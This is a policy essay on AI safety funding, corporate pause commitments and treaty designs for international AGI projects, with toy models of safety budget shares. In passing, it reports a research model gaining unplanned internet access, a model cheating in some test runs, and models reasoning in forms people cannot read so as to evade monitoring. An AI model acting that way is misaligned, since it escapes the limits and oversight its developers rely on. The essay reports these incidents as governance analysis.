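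For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic shared a private version of its August report and extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

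Such access makes a company's safety efforts easier to check, but it gives the inspectors no control over the safety budget. They could report that safety gets 6 percent of research compute, for example, but couldn't require the company to raise that share to 12 percent.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes regular reports on how much compute goes to AI research, safety research and customers, with independent auditors to check them. Lifland argues that nearly any rule to slow AI research needs these reports, since a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. A White House accord of September 2026 is much weaker than this proposal. According to Gan, six AI and chip companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to have independent auditors assess the controls, but the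 accord reserves no compute for safety.

### Commitments under competition

In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy the unilateral commitments to pause training if its safeguards weren't ready for a model's capabilities. It argued in the revised policy that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic's roadmap, whose archived goals date from the same month, sets targets with dates. The company can change these targets and keeps a public record of the changes.

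That argument is reasonable for a company that would lose its place to a more careless competitor. It also weakens the original case for selling frontier models. If Anthropic can't risk stopping when its own safeguards fall short, being at the frontier has given it less freedom to act safely than the case assumed. The company still has its influence on policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes laws that would let the government block risky training and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

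Critics of Anthropic want more than that. In November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the February decision, and they counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers included safety researchers and people who want faster AI development, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as losing allies who helped to make it.

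*Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) suggests that Anthropic feels free to favour its business aggressively because it believes in its own commitment to safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits the company with doing some good things at substantial cost and calls its safety culture relatively strong but inadequate. The 6 percent figure can't settle this disagreement, because nobody knows what a less committed company in the same position would have spent.

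OpenAI provides the clearest case of a company giving up capability for safety. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes that followed. Frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI had also announced a two-week pause in some of its training in August.

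OpenAI lost research time to these pauses and made them without waiting for its rivals. But the pauses were short, and OpenAI had a strong private motive, since a model that escapes can damage its developer first. They are better evidence that a company will give up research time to keep its own models under control than that it will do so for everyone else's safety.

A week after the September pause ended, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over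 AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right, but the dispute matters for the inspection agreements because inspectors learn a lot from staff. The three researchers said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If staff are less willing to disagree openly, METR would find it harder to learn what it needs, regardless of the access its agreement gives it.

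### Would a project of states do better?

A project with no close competitor could slow down without losing its members to a rival, so Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause commitments wouldn't apply. But no leading developer has ever been in that position, so the companies' record can't show what a developer would do in it. A project that competed with companies, or with another group of states, would face much the same pressure as Anthropic.

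Changing the owners may matter less than it seems. Trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic elect most of its board, yet the company put about 6 percent of its research compute into safety in the week it measured. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so this isn't a clean test. But it suggests that owners with good intentions are not enough if nothing requires them to spend a particular share on safety.

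A government has more reason than a company's shareholders to count the harm a catastrophe would do to its citizens. It can also pay for safety from taxes, without waiting for a surplus. But companies' safety spending partly reflects the beliefs of founders and staff who joined because they feared AI. A project run by defence or industry ministries might have fewer such people and stronger reasons to keep its findings secret.

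Member states would have more power to secure access for their inspectors than METR has to secure its own. METR works under agreements the companies chose to sign, while a government paying for a tenth of a project could insist on access before contributing. The treaty could also protect staff who talk to inspectors. But the inspectors would still work for the members, who might all prefer to hide a problem from the rest of the world, so countries outside the project would have reason to want their own assessors.

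## How do proposed AGI projects tie safety to capability?

States that founded an AGI project could use its treaty to set rules that no AI company has to follow today, such as spending a minimum share of the budget on safety. Researchers have published several designs, which differ in how firmly they tie the capability members would pay for to the safety everyone needs.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single secure facility that would be the only place in the world where anyone could legally build advanced AI. MAGIC is now mainly of historical interest, but later designs share some of its features. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a partnership of the United States, its allies and leading Western companies, similar to the Joint Strike Fighter programme, in which several countries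 shared the cost of developing the F-35.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) is for middle-sized economies that have AI researchers, data and chips but can't stay at the frontier alone. In Forethought's January 2026 plan, the philosopher William MacAskill borrows from Intelsat, through which governments jointly owned communications satellites.

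AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July (Axios, *First look*, 2026), recommends "Plan A", an agreement between the United States and China to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. Companies would still build the models, so Plan A is closer to a treaty than to a single project.

| Proposal | What members get | What everyone gets | What ties safety to capability | What it forbids outside |
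|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | A share of the benefits, starting with scientific discoveries | Lower risk from a worldwide moratorium | No stronger model until the current one is provably safe | All training above a compute limit |
| Allied partnership | Access in tiers, with the United States first | Possibly some evidence about the project's safety | A head start that leaves time for testing | Nothing formally, but the newest chips go to the project |
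| Blueprint | Guaranteed cheap access, licences and research findings | Whatever the founders decide to release | Customers' demand for reliable AI | Nothing |
| Intelsat for AGI | Profits, votes and the right to buy frontier chips | Some equity and restricted access, for countries that obey the limits | A safety policy that needs two-thirds of the votes | Frontier training without the project's approval |
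| Plan A | A verified promise that the rival power isn't racing ahead | Access to models, nearly all frontier research and a share of the wealth | A joint ceiling on capability | Training outside monitored data centres |

### Making capability wait for safety

MAGIC ties safety to capability most tightly. Its researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, the state of the art in 2023, and redesign them until the models could be proven safe. They would build a more capable model only after that. If the proof failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

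Members of MAGIC couldn't get more capability without more safety, so their demand for capability should help fund safety. Because members might otherwise wait years for any benefit, Hausenloy and colleagues would begin with narrow scientific systems, such as successors to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. These would be less dangerous than general models, but their discoveries would be harder to keep from non-members. The proposal also doesn't specify who would judge the proof of safety, and members waiting for the next model would want a lenient judge.

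Plan A relies on a capability limit rather than a proof of safety. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor to the plan, American and Chinese companies would train their models in data centres that both governments monitor. The governments would set the limit and raise it together. In the mid-2030s, they would hold it at the level of the most gifted humans and use models of that level to work on alignment for about ten years.

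Once a company reaches the ceiling, it can't gain by moving chips from safety to capability. However, the ceiling doesn't require it to use its spare chips for safety. It could use them to serve customers, as the company in Larsen and Dean's example does with most of the compute it frees by cutting back capability research.

The two governments would also have to agree on what the ceiling covers. Plan A gives an example set in 2031, in which a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning while they work. American regulators want to ban the technique, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell until China accepts a ban that applies to both countries.

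*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that agreements between states are supposed to replace this kind of contest with a procedure. A Plan A author replied that the team had debated how much structure to add and would welcome a better procedure, but still considered the plan a significant improvement on the status quo. It may be, but settling each dispute by bargaining power favours the two largest states. Other countries would join Plan A as observers with little or no vote, and so would depend on those two for protection.

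### Selling reliability and buying time

The Blueprint relies on customer demand to tie safety to capability. Abecassis and colleagues argue that valuable industries won't use AI widely until they can control and trust it, and call reliable AI an "unmet market need". They think middle-sized economies could meet this need because they have strong data protection and the rule of law.

However, customers have little reason to pay for protecting other countries from a catastrophe. The partnership would also have strong competitors, since established companies can offer reliability too. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, cheated in less than 1 percent of runs in Gray Swan's tests.

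The Blueprint's more distinctive product is independence. A government that relies on a foreign company's model could lose access in a political dispute. Members of the partnership would own their model together, which would give them an assurance of access that no foreign company can sell. They might therefore pay more than the market price for the model, and some of the difference could go to safety.

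They would first need a model worth owning. According to the Blueprint, the United States had AI computing power equal to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, while the other G7 countries had 79,000 combined. The Blueprint projects that a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028. Anthropic's quarterly bill for compute and infrastructure was already close to that by mid-2026. That bill includes the cost of serving customers, but it suggests that staying at the frontier will cost far more than one training run.

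In Belfield's proposed partnership, safety depends on a head start over rivals. The United States and its allies control most of the supply chain for advanced chips, so a joint project could get far enough ahead to have time to test its models. Including allies would also make secrecy harder than in the Manhattan Project, because governments and companies would want evidence before paying for each new stage.

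A head start lets the project be careful but doesn't require it to be. Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions and to notify or consult its allies. Allies could threaten to withdraw if they thought the project was neglecting safety, but if they withdrew they would lose access to its models. Belfield ranks the partnership as safer than a private or purely national project, but less feasible than either.

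### What would the projects forbid outside?

MAGIC's members would make cloud-computing companies block any training run above a set size, and would lower the limit as algorithms improved. Under Forethought's summary, members would also ban all frontier training outside the project, but its draft treaty would let a member train a model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations if the project approved and could verify that the model wasn't gaining a meaningful ability to automate AI research. A non-member that exceeded that limit would lose all AI-related trade with members.

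Belfield's proposal would have a similar effect without a formal ban. Chipmakers would sell their newest chips first, and perhaps only, to the partnership, which could resell them after training its own model. Other companies could still build smaller models or adapt the partnership's. Under Plan A, the United States and China would move almost all AI chips to monitored data centres. Plan A estimates that they could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and assumes that a government might hide the rest for a secret project.

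All these limits would let a project charge more for capability and would prevent some of the danger that outside developers create. But a monopoly doesn't have to spend its extra income on safety. It could spend 1 percent on safety and still keep its members, because they would have no other project to join.

The project would also have a financial reason to keep a ban in place too long. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, warns that some groups may try to keep limits even after safe development becomes possible, while AI developers try to meet the conditions for lifting them whether or not the danger has passed. Finke reviewed arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that specifies when the whole treaty should end.

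Finke recommends a fixed period of limits, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing them. It would be sensible to keep that organisation separate from any AGI project that profits from the limits. Forethought's draft treaty requires permanent arrangements to replace it within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

### Restricting only the most dangerous capabilities

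Broad bans would also stop outside companies from building helpful AI. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill therefore suggests a narrower monopoly. It would cover only very large training runs aimed at a particularly dangerous capability. The main one is automating AI research or chip design, because this could speed up progress so much that people would have little time to respond. Another is creating technologies such as engineered pathogens.

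MacAskill thinks this rule would be enforceable because only a few developers can afford such large runs. The project could regularly audit each run or place its own supervisors inside the company. Regulators might not be able to define every forbidden capability in advance, but the law against financial fraud doesn't list every kind of fraud either.

Governments would also pay for capabilities that help society manage AI. MacAskill's examples include AI that forecasts events, analyses policy, finds agreements between rivals or teaches decision-makers quickly. Governments could support these with grants, prizes or advance market commitments, in which buyers promise to pay for a product that doesn't exist yet if it meets an agreed standard.

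Suppose a forecasting system would cost 60 to develop and be worth 10 to each of ten states. No state would pay for it alone. If each promised to pay 7 on delivery, a company could build it and make a profit of 10, and each state would gain 3. The states would pay nothing if the system failed the agreed test. If the test is poorly chosen, a company might still pass it with a system that isn't much use.

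Selective development could lower the danger from each unit of capability while leaving most companies free to operate. Some helpful systems would be worth sharing with rivals. For example, if both sides had AI that was good at finding agreements, each could gain from the other's system as well as its own.

MacAskill acknowledges two weaknesses in the plan. First, regulators might overlook a dangerous capability, or someone might fine-tune a permitted model until it had a forbidden one. Second, it could be hard to tell what a training run is aimed at, since a model that writes excellent software will probably help with AI research whatever its developer intended.

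Funding is also a problem for this design. Outside companies would compete to sell ordinary capability, so the project could charge little extra for it. Its only exclusive product would be the dangerous kind of AI that nobody else could build. If the project sold that to pay for safety, its safety budget would depend on its most dangerous work. Public money would suit this design better.

### Who sets the safety share?

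Forethought's plan gives the United States 52 percent of the project's equity and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. It reserves 10 percent for countries in good standing, including non-members that obey the training limits, and leaves 23 percent for sale. Countries vote in proportion to their equity, while companies can buy only non-voting equity.

Major decisions include the constraints on a model's values, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights. They need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. A simple majority decides everything else. The draft doesn't list the budget as a major decision, so the United States could apparently decide alone what share of it goes to safety. A two-thirds majority must agree on a "responsible scaling policy", but that policy could require tests before deployment without setting a level of spending.

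Giving every member an equal say might not help much. Suppose ten identical members have agreed on a total budget and must decide what share of it, s, to spend on safety. Each values capability at 9 ln(1 − s) and safety at ln(s). Doubling the safety budget is then worth the same amount to a member whatever its size, and doubling the capability budget is always worth nine times that amount.

A member's favourite share is the one at which moving a little more money to safety would gain as much as it lost in capability:

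9 / (1 − s) = 1 / s

This gives s = 0.1, so all ten members vote to spend 10 percent on safety. Now suppose there are 190 states in the world, including the ten members. All 190 value safety at ln(s), but only the members benefit from capability. The best share for the whole group satisfies a different equation:

90 / (1 − s) = 190 / s

This gives s = 190/280, or about 68 percent. The members choose too little safety because the other 180 states have no say. The members are not free riding on each other, and none has broken a promise.

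The table shows how much members would lose if the project spent more on safety. The middle column gives each member's net loss, after counting the extra safety it gets, as an equivalent cut in the capability it would have had at a 10 percent safety share.

| Safety share | Net loss to each member, as a cut in capability | Share of the possible worldwide gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 0% |
| 15% | 1.2% | 27% |
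| 20% | 4% | 45% |
| 30% | 12% | 69% |
| 50% | 34% | 93% |
| 68% | 56% | 100% |

Doubling the share from 10 to 20 percent would achieve almost half of the possible gain and would be as bad for members as losing 4 percent of their capability. Members lose little from the first increases because small changes near their preferred share hardly matter to them, but they lose much more from later increases.

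The figures depend on the invented values, on counting every state equally, and on the assumption that capability neither helps nor harms outsiders. If the project shared its models widely enough that each outsider valued capability at ln(1 − s), the best share would fall from 68 to 41 percent. If capability endangered outsiders, the best share would rise above 68 percent.

### Setting a spending floor

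A treaty could set a minimum share of a project's resources for safety and require a large majority to lower it. The minimum should be a percentage, unlike OpenAI's promise of a fixed amount of compute. It should also cover both staff and compute, since a safety team can't do much with only one.

The floor couldn't be very high if members had good alternatives. Suppose the project would carry on unchanged if a state left, and the state could spend the same money on outside models while still benefiting from the project's safety work. With a safety share of 20 percent, the state would leave if outside models gave it more than 89 percent of the capability it would have had at a 10 percent share. With a safety share of 68 percent, that threshold would fall to 36 percent.

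The project would also need a way to enforce the floor. Forethought's plan would encrypt each model's weights and distribute the parts among the nine founders, so that nobody could use the model unless at least six of them agreed. The founders could refuse to unlock a new model until auditors confirmed that the project had met its safety budget. Members would then have to pay for safety before they got the capability. This would work only if at least four founders were willing to delay a model they all wanted.

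### Checking what counts as safety

Managers could meet a spending floor on paper by relabelling capability work as safety. If half of a 20 percent safety budget went to relabelled work, true safety spending would fall to the 10 percent that members originally wanted. If auditors could limit relabelled work to a quarter of that budget, true safety spending would be 15 percent.

Auditors can usefully ask whether customers would have paid for the work anyway. Customers would pay for a model that is more accurate at tax law, so that work doesn't need money from a safety fund, even if it makes the model more reliable. Many safety benchmarks mostly track capability, so auditors could also check whether a method makes a model safer than others of equal ability. Neither test is perfect, because some research improves both capability and safety. The treaty might have to count only part of that research's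 cost as safety spending.

Auditors would need detailed records of how researchers used their time and chips. The auditors should also answer to someone other than the project's managers, and preferably to someone outside its membership as well.

### Publishing the research

*AI 2040 transparency plan*, from the team behind Plan A, recommends publishing almost everything about frontier research, including algorithms, code and experiments, while keeping model weights and some training data secret. Anyone could buy computing time in the research data centres and run experiments on the latest models, which would let many more people study the models' safety. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* similarly argues that transparency would let people learn which practices are frightening and stop them.

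A duty to publish would also make relabelling harder, because outside experts could examine the project's records. In the ten-member example, it would help the safety work that members paid for reach the other 180 states, but it wouldn't change the members' favourite safety share.

Publishing capability research would also weaken the incentive to race. A company might make its models stronger by letting them reason in a form that people can't read. If it had to publish the method immediately, rivals could copy it, and the company would gain little advantage from making its models harder to monitor. This fits Gan's result that companies would slow down if they all published their capability findings immediately.

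Publishing algorithms under Plan A would shrink the surplus that could pay for safety. Companies could still sell access to their models, but competitors with the same algorithms would push prices down. Plan A would therefore depend more on regulation and less on income from exclusive capability.

Secret projects could also use what the companies published. By the transparency plan's very rough estimate, 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under full publication, compared with 14 percent if researchers had to stay inside a sealed facility. In a discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argued that someone could publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that around 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. They disagree about whether controlling chips is enough, and a project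 that published its algorithms would be relying on the second commenter being right.

The plan would limit the data leaving each research site to about one megabyte per second, to stop anyone from stealing the weights. At that rate, someone could still copy out a one-terabyte model in less than 12 days, so the sites would also need to check outgoing data carefully.

Full publication could also lead companies to avoid research that might make their models look bad, such as tests for deception. The plan's term for this is "safety theater". A treaty could reduce the problem by making the most important tests compulsory.

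### A levy on capability sales

The project could charge non-members a levy on model access and spend the proceeds on safety. Countries that benefit from its safety work without joining would then help pay for it. As with any charge for safety, the price of models from outside the project would limit how much the levy could raise.

Members could cancel most of a levy's benefit by cutting their own safety spending. Suppose the project in the ten-member example has a budget of 100 and spends 10 of it on safety, and a levy brings in another 10 for safety. Members would then prefer to spend only 1 of their own budget on safety, so total safety spending would rise from 10 to 11. If the treaty set a floor of 10 on their own safety spending, the total would be 20.

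### Votes for outsiders

Voting rights would give outsiders direct influence over the safety share, but a simple majority vote could lead to extreme results. In the example, each member wants to spend 10 percent on safety, while outsiders would vote for 100 percent because they get nothing from capability. The share would stay at 10 percent if members had most of the votes, but if outsiders did, the project would build no capability and the members would probably leave.

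The project could average the shares that states ask for, weighted by their votes. If members had three quarters of the votes and asked for 10 percent, and outsiders had the rest and asked for 100 percent, the average would be 32.5 percent. But members would soon learn to ask for zero, which would reduce the average to 25 percent.

It might be better to let outsiders veto any cut to the safety floor but not raise it. They could then protect the original agreement, and members would know the most they could have to give up for safety. Outsiders would also have less reason to make extreme demands if the project gave them access to its models, because they would lose something if capability research stopped.

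Forethought's plan gives non-member countries little representation. They can receive equity, but a country needs more than 1 percent of the investment for a seat on the board. If 180 countries shared 5 percent of the equity equally, each would have less than 0.03 percent.

### A separate safety project

States could instead pool their money for safety research and leave capability to others. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests an AI Safety Project modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion experiment. The project would bring together leading researchers, give them large amounts of compute and access to companies' models, and publish its safety findings for use worldwide.

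A separate safety project wouldn't build stronger models, so it would add little danger of its own. It could also be much smaller than an AGI project. If states would pay 100 into a joint project that spent 10 percent on safety, a separate project would need only 10 to do the same safety work. In the earlier ten-state example, states contributed ten times as much when the activity also produced capability worth 9 per unit. If that ratio held here, states would pay 10 into the separate project, which would provide as much safety as the joint one without a larger capability programme. This combines two invented examples, so it is only a rough guide, but it shows that a joint project can attract far more money without providing more safety.

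The separate project's researchers would need access to frontier models. Ho and colleagues worry that companies would refuse, because visiting researchers might copy the weights or learn how to reproduce the model. But they note that researchers can develop many tests using ordinary access to a model's outputs. Interpretability research may need the weights, but not necessarily those of the newest model.

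Access to frontier models looks somewhat easier to get than it did in 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier. Open-weight models can't replace access to the newest models for every purpose, since a new model may fail in ways that older ones don't. Governments could require companies that sell to them to provide that access.

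A separate project could also take safety researchers away from the companies where they have the most influence. Ho and colleagues suggest letting them work for both. A researcher could then test an idea at the project and help apply it at a company, although the two employers would have to agree on what the researcher could share.

The harder problem is giving states a reason to pay for a public good. Ho and colleagues suggest that members could jointly own other commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply, as happens at CERN. Members might also gain trained staff and early warning of dangerous capabilities. These benefits would probably be worth much less than access to a frontier model. If the inventions became valuable enough to attract large contributions, members might push the project towards capability research.

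An AGI project could pay for a separate safety institute by giving it a fixed share of the joint budget. The project's managers would no longer decide how to spend that money, and auditors could easily check that the project had paid it. The institute would still need access to the project's models, so the treaty would have to guarantee access as well as funding.
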